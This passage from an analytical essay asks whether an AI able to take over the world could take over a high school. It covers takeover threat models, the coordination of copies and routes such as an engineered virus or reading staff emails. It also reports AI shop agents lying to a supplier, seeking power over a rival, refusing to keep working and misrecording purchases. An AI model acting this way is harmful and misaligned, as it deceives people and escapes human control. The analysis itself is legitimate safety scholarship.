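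The forward argument doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, because its first premise is about what a particular AI could do. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody needs to be able to take over the world, just as no single car needs to be able to cause a traffic jam.

Their account does suggest, though, that teachers could lose some of their power over schools. That power comes from the school's need for teachers to turn up, and a strike would matter less if AI tutors did most of the teaching. The board might approve every step, from the timetabling software to the tutors, so no AI would have acted against the wishes of those entitled to decide. By the definition used here, no AI would have taken over the school, even if nobody on the board still knew how it worked or how to run it without the software. Some schools might also close, since a high school is largely an investment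 in human skills, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in those skills once they expect machines to have them.

### One copy, a million copies or every AI

So far, "the AI" has gone undefined. Someone who says that an AI could take over the world may be thinking of a vast number of programs working together, while someone who says that an AI could never take over their old school is probably thinking of one chatbot.

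Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than we are, simply because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the hardware to run a huge number of copies:

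number of copies for a year ≈ (computing used for training) ÷ (computing one copy uses in a year).

Suppose training an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ per year. The computing power used for training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million. If the copies turned against us, they could earn money, recruit human allies and look for places to run where nobody could switch them off. Their number would keep growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans.

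The difference in size seems at first to support the claim that an AI able to take over the world could take over a high school. In a school with 1,000 pupils and 100 staff, a million copies of the AI would amount to about 900 per person. Across the whole world, each copy would have to deal with 8,000 people. A million copies can also do anything that one copy can, because the extra copies can sit idle.

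Having many copies helps an AI less when the target is small. A million copies can each write software, hold a remote job or search a different network for weaknesses at the same time, but a school has only one principal to persuade. Nine hundred copies emailing the same chemistry teacher would not be nine hundred times as convincing as one, and she would probably block them all. If an AI is a danger to the world only because there are so many copies of it, it may be little more able to take over a school than a clever, tireless stranger on the phone.

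A million copies of an AI also count as one agent only if they work together, and people who debate this online disagree about how easy that would be. Copies could share what each had learned, and AIs with different goals might agree to build a successor that pursued a mixture of those goals. But an AI that is shown another's code still has to check that the other actually runs on it, and AIs may understand their own thinking about as badly as we understand ours. If the copies came into conflict, "the AI" in "the AI could take over the world" would no longer refer to a single agent.

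The problem gets worse if "AI" means all AI systems together. They include the school's own spam filter and whatever systems the police use, and nothing guarantees that they work toward the same goal. Together they might one day run the world in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it doesn't follow that any one of them could run a school.

The one who takes over may be a human using an AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whichever humans control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. If a deputy principal used an AI to force out his boss, the deputy, not the AI, would have taken over the school.

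### One human among the chimpanzees

An argument from internet forums seems to give the sceptic a counterexample. Humanity dominates the planet, and chimpanzees survive only where we let them. Yet one human in the forest with a band of wild chimpanzees could not take over the band, even though he is much more intelligent than they are. So humans seem able to take over the world but not a small group of apes.

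People who use the comparison generally argue instead that humans became powerful much more by working together and building up knowledge and tools over generations than through raw intelligence. If so, a single AI slightly smarter than us would be like the man in the forest, and probably couldn't take over the world on its own. This argument has some force, though an AI might be able to make copies of itself, which the man can't do.

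The example fails because a counterexample needs a single agent that could take over the planet but not the band, and this one switches between a man and humanity. The man alone can't take over either. Humanity has taken over the planet, and it could also take over the band by sending a team with dart guns, trucks and fencing.

The resources change as well. We imagine the man with nothing but his wits, whereas humanity has rifles and bulldozers. A dart gun and a truck would improve his chances with the band a good deal, but he would then be relying on the thousands of other people who made them.

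The same switch is easy to make with AI. Anyone who imagines a hundred million coordinated systems taking over the world must also imagine all of them, rather than one chatbot, trying to take over the school.

The comparison still partly supports the sceptic. Humanity dominates chimpanzees mainly by clearing the forests they live in and by keeping some of them in cages. It would be much harder to get a wild band to feed where we choose and follow the leader we choose while it remained wild. Field researchers can need years just to get wild chimpanzees to tolerate them. An AI might likewise control everything a school depends on, from its budget to its electricity, and still have trouble getting the pupils to obey.

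## Whether one scale of ability covers both tasks

The forward argument works if both takeovers fall on a common scale of difficulty. Psychologists have built such scales for exams since the mid-twentieth century, and their formulas show exactly what the argument assumes about an AI.

### One ability

In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a formula for the chance that someone gets a test question right. Each person has one number for ability, each question has one number for difficulty, and only the gap between them matters:

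chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = ability − difficulty.

Mathematicians call this S-shaped curve the logistic function. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of success, and that chance gets closer to 100% the further their ability exceeds the difficulty.

Suppose an AI has an ability of 3, taking over the world has a difficulty of 2, and taking over a school has a difficulty of −1. The AI's chance is then 0.73 for the world and 0.98 for the school. (These numbers are only illustrations, as are all the other abilities, weights and difficulties in these examples. Nobody has measured any of them.)

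A weaker AI with an ability of 0 would have a 0.12 chance of taking over the world and a 0.73 chance of taking over the school. Both chances are lower than the stronger AI's, but success at the school is still more likely, as it would be at any level of ability. So if Rasch's formula describes AIs correctly, any AI that could take over the world could also take over the school, whatever minimum chance of success we take "could" to require.

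Rasch also assumed that extra ability helps equally with every question. Test designers often drop this assumption and give each question its own steepness, a number that multiplies *x*. Suppose the steepness is 1 for the world but only 0.2 for the school, because so much depends on whether the principal happens to trust the AI. (Hanania thinks intelligence makes little difference in politics, which would mean a low steepness.) An AI with an ability of 5 would then have a 95% chance of taking over the world and a 77% chance with the school. This AI could do both if "could" means having a better than even chance, but it could take over only the world if "could" means having at least a 90% chance.

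### Two abilities

A bigger assumption is that an AI has only one ability that matters. Suppose it has two, technical and social, and the two takeovers draw on them in different proportions. Then

*x* = (technical weight × technical ability) + (social weight × social ability) − difficulty.

Say that taking over the world is mostly a technical job, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a difficulty of 4. Taking over a school is mostly a social one, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and a difficulty of only 1. Here is how two AIs would do:

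| AI | *x* for the world | Chance | *x* for the school | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical 6, social 0 | 5.4 + 0 − 4 = 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Technical 6, social 4 | 5.4 + 0.4 − 4 = 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.6 + 3.6 − 1 = 3.2 | 0.96 |

The AI with poor social skills would probably take over the world but fail at the school, even though the school has the lower difficulty. Raising its social ability to 4 makes it more likely to succeed at the school than at the world, as we expected. With these weights, an AI is more likely to take over the world than the school only if its technical ability exceeds its social ability by more than 3.75, so the inference holds even for an AI with fairly uneven abilities.

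The result also depends on how technical the work of taking over the world is. If the weights for the world were 0.5 and 0.5, the lopsided AI's chance there would fall to 0.27, below its 0.40 at the school. It would no longer be a counterexample, because it probably couldn't take over the world either. Its chance is higher for the world than for the school only if the technical weight is above 0.6. People who imagine a takeover by engineered virus will put the weight well above that, and people who imagine an AI winning over one government after another will put it well below.

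People could also disagree about whether the two abilities should be added. Adding them lets one make up for the other, so an AI with a technical ability of 50 would have a 98% chance of taking over the school even if its social skills did not improve. Perhaps it could calculate what to tell each teacher. But some jobs need both skills. If the AI also had to pass a purely social hurdle with a difficulty of 1, a social ability of 0 would give it a 27% chance of passing, and its overall chance could be no higher than that, whatever its technical ability. Anyone who thinks a superb scientific mind would easily run a school is assuming that technical ability can substitute for social skill.

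### What test scores suggest

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He suggested that all the subjects drew on a single general intelligence. Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare models, tend to do well on others.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that they rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. This supports Alexander's view that abilities rise together.

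Epoch AI points out that part of the agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. Similarly, across ages five to eighteen, taller children tend to read much better, but among children of the same age, height is a poor predictor of reading ability.

A correlation of this size also allows the exceptions that the third premise rules out. Suppose technical and social ability had a correlation of 0.7 and both followed a bell curve. Among AIs two standard deviations above average in technical ability (roughly the top 2%), about one in forty would be below average socially.

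Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number for general capability. Epoch fits a logistic curve to each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its index value. The curves differ in steepness, so Epoch does not make Rasch's assumption that extra ability helps equally on every benchmark. But it does assume that one ability is enough to describe a model, so the method would produce a single number for each model even if AIs had no single general ability. Epoch calls the index an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together.

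A better test is how well that single number predicts the scores. It predicts them very well across 39 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which also describes a principal component analysis. This method doesn't assume a single ability in advance. It finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The leading sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight, so a model that did well by this measure tended to do well on all of them.

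Only one other pattern stood out from the noise, and it was borderline. Some models were unusually good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one number summarizes AIs' scores so well. AIs may have a single underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. The scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern and the money developers spend on training data for particular industries are both slight evidence for separate abilities.

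If AIs have one underlying ability, training an AI in biology also makes it better at handling a principal. If the abilities are separate, it gets better with principals only when somebody trains it for that or something similar. Even if nobody trains an AI to take over a school, developers would probably train some of the relevant skills, because many companies want AIs that can close a sale or calm an angry customer.

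Benchmarks can't settle whether one scale of ability covers both tasks, because they mostly test other things. The twelve with the largest weights in Epoch's main component cover subjects like mathematics, coding, science and games. None tests whether a model can keep reluctant people doing what it wants for months. Epoch suggests checking whether general capability predicts scores on a very unusual test, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

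### Easy for people, hard for machines

We think a school would be easy to take over because we judge difficulty by what is easy for people. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch, discuss a way to predict which skills will be hard for AI. If nearly everyone is about equally good at something, evolution has probably spent a long time improving it, and machines will struggle to match us. Chess ability, by contrast, varies greatly between people. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to go from ordinary club player to world champion. Human brains don't differ by nearly that much, so evolution can't have been selecting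 hard for chess. Erdil calls the rule a tendency with counterexamples.

Erdil's reasoning gives only partial support to sceptics who point out that a school runs on ordinary social skills. Almost everybody can tell when someone across a table is annoyed, and this reasoning implies that reading a face should therefore be hard for an AI. But people differ enormously in whether they can get thirty teenagers to put their phones away, so running a classroom needn't be much harder for an AI than it is for us. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since people who can't control a class may also lack the ordinary skills.

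There is much better evidence that AIs and people can find different things hard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small video games launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in AI reasoning. The player sees a coloured grid and has a few controls but no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. The best AI model scored 0.5%.

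The score depends on how efficiently a model finishes each level, so it doesn't mean the model solved one game in 200. For each level a model finishes, its score is the human number of moves divided by its own, squared. A model that needs ten times as many moves as a person scores (1/10)² = 1%. Later levels also count for more. Even so, the models did far worse than ordinary people with no preparation.

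The same models were very good at things most people can't do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests, noted that language models scored above 90% in many categories of MMLU, a broad exam covering academic subjects, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. The survey took this as a sign that knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities. But one AI's scores can't show that, because a model with a single ability would also score high on an easy test and low on a hard one. Comparing AIs with people gives better evidence, because if people find the puzzles easier than the exam and AIs find the opposite, no single scale of difficulty can hold for both.

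A sceptic could use this against the second premise. Perhaps all AIs fall on one scale, but taking over a school is harder than taking over the world. The forward argument would keep its form, but its conclusion would be reversed, so that an AI that could take over a school could take over the world.

### How long the gaps last

The gap between people and machines on ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model can keep notes as it plays. With an adapted setup that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard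 one. In the contest for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

An AI that fails at something people find easy may be good at it within months. Even if today's AIs would be hopeless at running a school, that is limited reassurance, because it could change fairly soon.

The difference between the two setups also shows how hard it is to say what a model "can" do. In an extreme case, already known when the games came out, a model called Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone on a variant of one game and 97.1% with extra software that researchers had built around it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. If an AI failed to take over a school, the cause might be the limits of its memory or software, which someone could fix in an afternoon without making the AI more intelligent.

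Games are much easier to practise than schools. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current AI systems can automate a field when the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Developers can then generate millions of practice problems and train the model on its successful attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this had already happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. A school provides no such exact check. An attempt to win over the staff could take a year, and if it failed, the staff would be harder to win over the next time.

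The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model's results impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and thought it would do best where answers can be checked. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports tentative results that fit this view, and discloses that its writers are known for taking a side in the debate.

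AI abilities are uneven even within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much the company's coding agents help its researchers. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

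Without more information, this difference isn't evidence against a common scale. Rasch's formula can account for it by giving the serving code a difficulty about 2.4 higher than the monitoring. To show that no common scale covers both tasks, you would need to find somebody better at the serving code than at the monitoring. Plenty of engineers probably are, since watching a training run all night is dull and people fall asleep. But that would again be a difference between people and AIs, and the third premise needs only a scale that works for AIs.

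OpenAI's figures over time fit a common scale quite well. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. If a single ability had risen, Rasch's *x* should have gone up by the same amount for both groups. It went up by about 1.0 for the shorter tasks and 1.3 for the longer ones. The comparison is rough because each figure averages over many different tasks, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

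METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. For the school question, this avoids defining the harder task as whichever one fewer AIs can do. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in AI research, models' abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Measuring them in schools would be harder still. A person can find out how long a programming task takes by doing it, but nobody knows how many hours of skilled work it takes to seize a high school, let alone the world. It isn't even clear that the answer would be a number of hours, since a thousand extra hours of emails might make the principal less willing to cooperate.

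### Superintelligence by definition

Defenders of the forward argument can reply that this objection doesn't apply to a superintelligence. Handling people is mental work, so a superintelligence would by definition be far better at it than the best humans. If the best human politicians and teachers have a social ability of, say, 4, then an AI with a technical ability of 6 and a social ability of 0 is not a superintelligence. A superintelligence would score above 4 on both, and its chance of taking over the school would be at least 0.95.

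This reply is good but limited. The definition sets a minimum for every ability, or nearly every one, which rules out the lopsided AIs that cause the problem. But running a school might be one of the exceptions. An AI that is far better than humans in general can also still be worse in some situations, and amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs. A sceptic who relies on such exceptions still needs to explain why the school would be one of them. Saying that it involves people isn't enough, because negotiation, teaching and politics do too, and a system that was worse than us at all of those would not meet the definition.

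But taking over the world might not require a superintelligence. In the two-ability example, the lopsided AI doesn't meet the definition of a superintelligence, yet it has an 80% chance of taking over the world and would be worse at running a school than many deputy principals. The reply therefore protects the inference only for superintelligences, but the forward argument needs it to hold for every AI that could take over the world.

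An AI this good at technical work might well be able to train itself, or a successor, to be better with people, though it would need people, or a very good simulation of them, to practise on. It would pass the school test only after that training, and an AI that could already take over the world would have no need to wait.

The question is whether broad AIs will arrive before lopsided ones can take over the world. Models closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3 quickly, which is a reason to expect breadth to come quickly too. But companies have put a lot of effort into coding and AI research, where they can check the results and progress helps them build the next model. If that effort produces an AI that can design a pandemic before any AI can manage a staff meeting, people who are waiting for trouble in schools will be looking for danger in the wrong place.

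## Knowing one particular place

An AI that was very good with people in general would still know very little, at first, about the people in a particular school. It might have read everything published on school management and still not know that the chemistry teacher's opinion settles most arguments in the staffroom. So a small target could be harder to take over than a large one because nobody has written much about it.

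### The caretaker and the boiler

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek published *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay on why central planners struggle to run an economy. Hayek drew attention to "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", as distinct from the scientific knowledge people usually think of, whose general rules experts can collect in one place. A shipper, for example, may earn his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Nearly everyone knows something of this kind that hardly anyone else does.

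Hayek argued that planners can't gather such knowledge centrally. Much of it soon goes out of date, and statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally. He concluded that planners should leave most decisions to the people who are there. Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they can learn enough from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

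A school depends on a great deal of local knowledge, the mostly unwritten facts about a place and its people that are learned by being there. Teachers know which colleagues trust each other and which no longer speak. The handbook may ban phones while everybody ignores the ban after lunch. The caretaker knows which fire door doesn't lock and what to do when the boiler cuts out. When union members work to rule, they do exactly what the written rules require and the work slows down, so the rules evidently leave a lot out.

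A new principal doesn't know about the boiler either. She leaves it to the caretaker, as Hayek would have advised, and he deals with it because he accepts her as principal. An AI running the school against the wishes of those entitled to decide who runs it couldn't count on him to do that. It would need to know more about the school than a legitimate principal does, and people would be less willing to tell it.

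An AI that took over the world one place at a time would have far more to learn than one that took over a single school, because the world includes the unwritten facts about every school, ministry and barracks. The school is harder to know than the world only if some route to world takeover lets the AI ignore nearly all of these facts.

### Ten thousand voters and one principal

Such routes may exist, because a large total is often easier to predict than any of the individuals in it. Suppose 10,000 people vote independently of one another, and each chooses candidate A with a probability of 0.6. We expect A to get 60% of the vote. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from that, is

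√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0049, or about half a percentage point.

Two percentage points is about four standard deviations, so A's share would fall outside the range from 58% to 62% only about once in 20,000 elections. But if you had to guess how one particular voter voted, your best guess would be A, and you would be wrong 40% of the time. Adding another million voters would make A's share even more predictable but wouldn't improve that guess.

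A school has too few people to benefit much from this, and it has only one principal. If a staff of 100 voted with the same probabilities, A's share would land within two points of 60% only about four times in ten.

The calculation relies heavily on voters choosing independently. Suppose everybody has a 0.7 probability of choosing A, but a scandal before half of all elections cuts it to 0.5. Each voter still chooses A 60% of the time overall, but A's share comes out near 50% or near 70% and almost never near 60%, however many people vote. Real people copy their friends and watch the same news, which would presumably cover an AI trying to take over the world, so big populations can be very hard to predict.

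Hanania thinks the AI's task gets much harder as the number of people grows, because the number of pairs grows faster (three guests at a party make 3 pairs, but six make 15). To control mankind, an AI would have to understand how economies, governments and epidemics affect one another, and people have been poor at this. Even in hindsight, he says, it is hard to explain why one country had more covid cases than another.

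The two arguments are compatible. A jar of air contains more pairs of molecules than anyone could list, yet a physicist can predict its pressure very well because pressure depends on averages. The number of pairs of people matters if the AI's plan for taking power requires knowing how particular individuals will react to each other, rather than how people behave on average.

An AI could know enough to threaten the world with a virus and still know far too little to run a school. To kill nearly everyone, it would mostly need averages, such as roughly how many others an infected person meets, and wouldn't need to know who they are. The failures of epidemiology that Hanania mentions offer little reassurance, since researchers who could not predict when covid would peak in a given country could still predict that it would reach it.

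An AI that tried to win over one government after another would need to understand particular presidents and generals, and the people they listen to. If it could learn what it needed to know about dozens of governments, it could surely do the same for a school, even though journalists and historians write much less about staffrooms than about cabinets. So an AI that could take over the world this way looks able to take over a high school too, and Hanania's point about complexity strengthens that inference.

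Taking power through business falls somewhere between the two. A company can sell to millions of people by knowing how they behave on average, and losing any one customer hardly matters. But it also has a particular landlord, bank and regulator, and it may be unable to replace them.

Hanania's other argument is that nobody can rehearse a world takeover, and this makes a school the easier target by almost any route. An AI that failed at one of the many thousands of high schools could try another with a better idea of how principals react to threats, though it would still have to learn about the new school's staff, including its caretaker. A failed attempt to take over the world could put everybody on guard, and there is no other world to try. An AI could rehearse parts of a world takeover, such as breaking into a copy of a computer system, but not how billions of people would respond to a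 real one.

### A fridge in San Francisco

Nobody has published a trial in which an AI tries to take over a school, but several companies have put AIs in charge of small businesses, which also depend on local facts. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the trial lasted about a month and the shop lost money.

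Claudius made some of its mistakes because it didn't know the facts. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become an office craze, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also made up a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist either.

In other cases Claudius had the facts and used them badly. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the neighboring staff fridge had the same drink for free. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it much too willing to agree to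 requests.

A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that Claudius now had software for keeping track of customers, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. By then Andon Labs was also running machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* counted seven, with total sales of more than $14,000.

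Claudius's failures of knowledge were fairly easy to fix, at least when somebody could put the missing facts in a database, but its poor judgement lasted longer. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the AI that served as Claudius's boss, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had backed his choice. Claudius believed him, and then got so confused that it announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the organisers had to take control back from him.

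Local knowledge would have prevented this mistake, even though it looks like bad judgement. Anyone who had worked in that office for a month would have known who was joking and who had the right to appoint a boss.

### Reporters with a vending machine

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the machine in their newsroom. One AI ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive, starting with $1,000, according to Futurism. Within days the machine had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that reporters had persuaded it to buy for marketing, according to a Journal passage quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. It also ordered a live fish. The Journal's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, while PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* puts it at more than $1,000.

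The machine failed because office workers tricked it for fun, and a few hundred teenagers would presumably be at least as inventive.

Newer agents are harder to fool. In 2026 about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break one called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat a request as official, but Vendo refused. But *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens arrived at once. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the machine in Anthropic's office was now doing so well that he doubted humans could do much better. He added that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs.

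### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests AIs on a simulated vending machine, where nobody has to restock anything. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found that the best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. The Decoder reports that the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders and got stuck in loops. One Claude model wrongly decided it had to close the business, tried to contact the FBI and then refused to keep working.

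The second version of the test lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism. In August, three models ran competing machines on the same simulated street, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The competition makes the two results hard to compare directly.

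Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the model before it. An Andon Labs founder wrote, in a post that Backlist reproduced, that this was partly because other agents could exploit it more easily.

A simulation contains only the facts its makers put into it, so it has no equivalent of the caretaker's boiler. If a model does badly there, a lack of local knowledge can't be much of the reason. The model either failed to look for available information or used it poorly. Even a model that does very well in a simulation might struggle in a real shop, where it could lack local knowledge.

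### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs has also opened real shops. On April 10, 2026, it opened Andon Market in San Francisco, managed by an AI called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, and it keeps track of the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

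The shop was soon "limping along", with steep prices and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Five months after it opened, the $100,000 was down to $60,000. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought the shop sold nothing people wanted. Axel Backlund, the other founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could do each task but might lack something more strategic, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*. It is hard to know how much of the loss Luna caused, because there was no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with, and many boutiques run by people lose money in their first year.

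Some of Luna's errors plainly come from not knowing the shop. It keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a stray coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. When Luna sends him to the back of the shop, he sometimes doesn't go, because nobody would be watching the front. He said the job is "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, which fits Hayek's argument about local knowledge.

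Luna also forgets information. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which broke an attendance policy that Luna had written months earlier and lost track of. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and decide whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

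In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an AI called Mona a café, with a lease, a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported a promising first two weeks, and the café later passed a Swedish labour inspection. But according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. Avoiding the egg mistake required knowing that this particular kitchen had no stove, but the tomatoes were bad judgement, since anyone familiar with sandwiches could have seen the problem without knowing the café.

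Newer models have largely stopped selling below cost, and they seem much better at spotting forged instructions. PYMNTS reports that Luna, unlike earlier agents, understands when it is nearing bankruptcy. In 2026, models still had trouble keeping track of many things at once, remembering old decisions and knowing what was physically in the room. Anthropic has since released a much stronger model than Luna's, so these failures are weak evidence about what a stronger AI would get wrong.

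### Given, not seized

Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* introduces Andon Market with the common question of how chatbots could possibly take over the world. The shop partly answers it, because Luna has hired people and dealt with suppliers without a body. But Andon Labs supplied the lease and the money, and it legally employs everyone who works there. A reader of The Argument objected on similar grounds to the claim that an AI "manages a vending machine", pointing out that people had engineered the AI and the restricted setting it worked in.

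Running a business you were given is very different from seizing one. Nobody in Cow Hollow was trying to keep Luna out, and Andon Labs wanted it to succeed. Even if Andon Market were hugely profitable, that would be little evidence that an AI could take over a school that didn't want it.

Luna's losses are also weak evidence that an AI couldn't take over a high school. Luna decided what Andon Market sold, even though few people wanted to buy those products. An AI might likewise control a school while running it terribly, although parents would notice sooner than the shoppers on Union Street.

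In Project Vend, people kept taking control from the AI, first by requesting discounts and then by more or less electing Mihir. The closest an AI came to seizing something was in the simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in one of them a later model, Claude Fable 5, planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could dictate his prices. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. Fable 5 sought power over a rival business, but the rival was simulated and couldn't call the police as a real one could.

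### Reading the staff emails

Someone defending the forward argument can reply that an AI would get to know a school the way a new principal does, by reading, asking and watching. New principals manage this within a year or so, and nobody considers it superhuman.

An AI would be far better than a principal at reading the school's documents. Staff emails, minutes and incident reports contain a lot of local knowledge that nobody meant to record, such as who copies whom into a complaint and whose meetings people avoid. To know who trusts whom in a staff of 100, a principal would have to keep track of 9,900 relationships, since one person may trust another who doesn't trust them. No principal could do that, but an AI with the whole email archive could make a decent guess at many of them. Matthew Lane was 19 when he obtained the records of millions of pupils, so a capable AI could plausibly obtain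 one school's email.

Asking works less well for an intruder. Mona found out about the stove because the baristas accepted it as their manager and wanted the café to work. If a stranger emailed a school to ask which fire door didn't lock, the school wouldn't answer and might call the police. An AI could pretend to be a parent or a school inspector, but each lie would make it more likely that someone checked.

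To watch a place, an AI needs cameras and has to understand what they show. Even counting the stock on a shelf can go wrong. Starbucks dropped an AI stock-counting system after nine months, following reports that it miscounted (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). Luna's trouble with the electrical cover suggests that an AI also has to remember what people have told it. Understanding images and remembering conversations are both ordinary technical problems, and developers have strong commercial reasons to solve them.

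For an AI that is good at learning, then, the need for local knowledge mainly causes delay. This delay still matters because the third premise compares what one AI could do on a single date. An AI with a finished virus could release it tomorrow, but it might need weeks of reading to learn whose support would win over the rest of the school's staff. During those weeks, it could threaten the world but not take over that school. If the AI could choose its target, though, it might avoid this delay by picking a school whose emails it had already read.

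## Who defends a school and who defends the world

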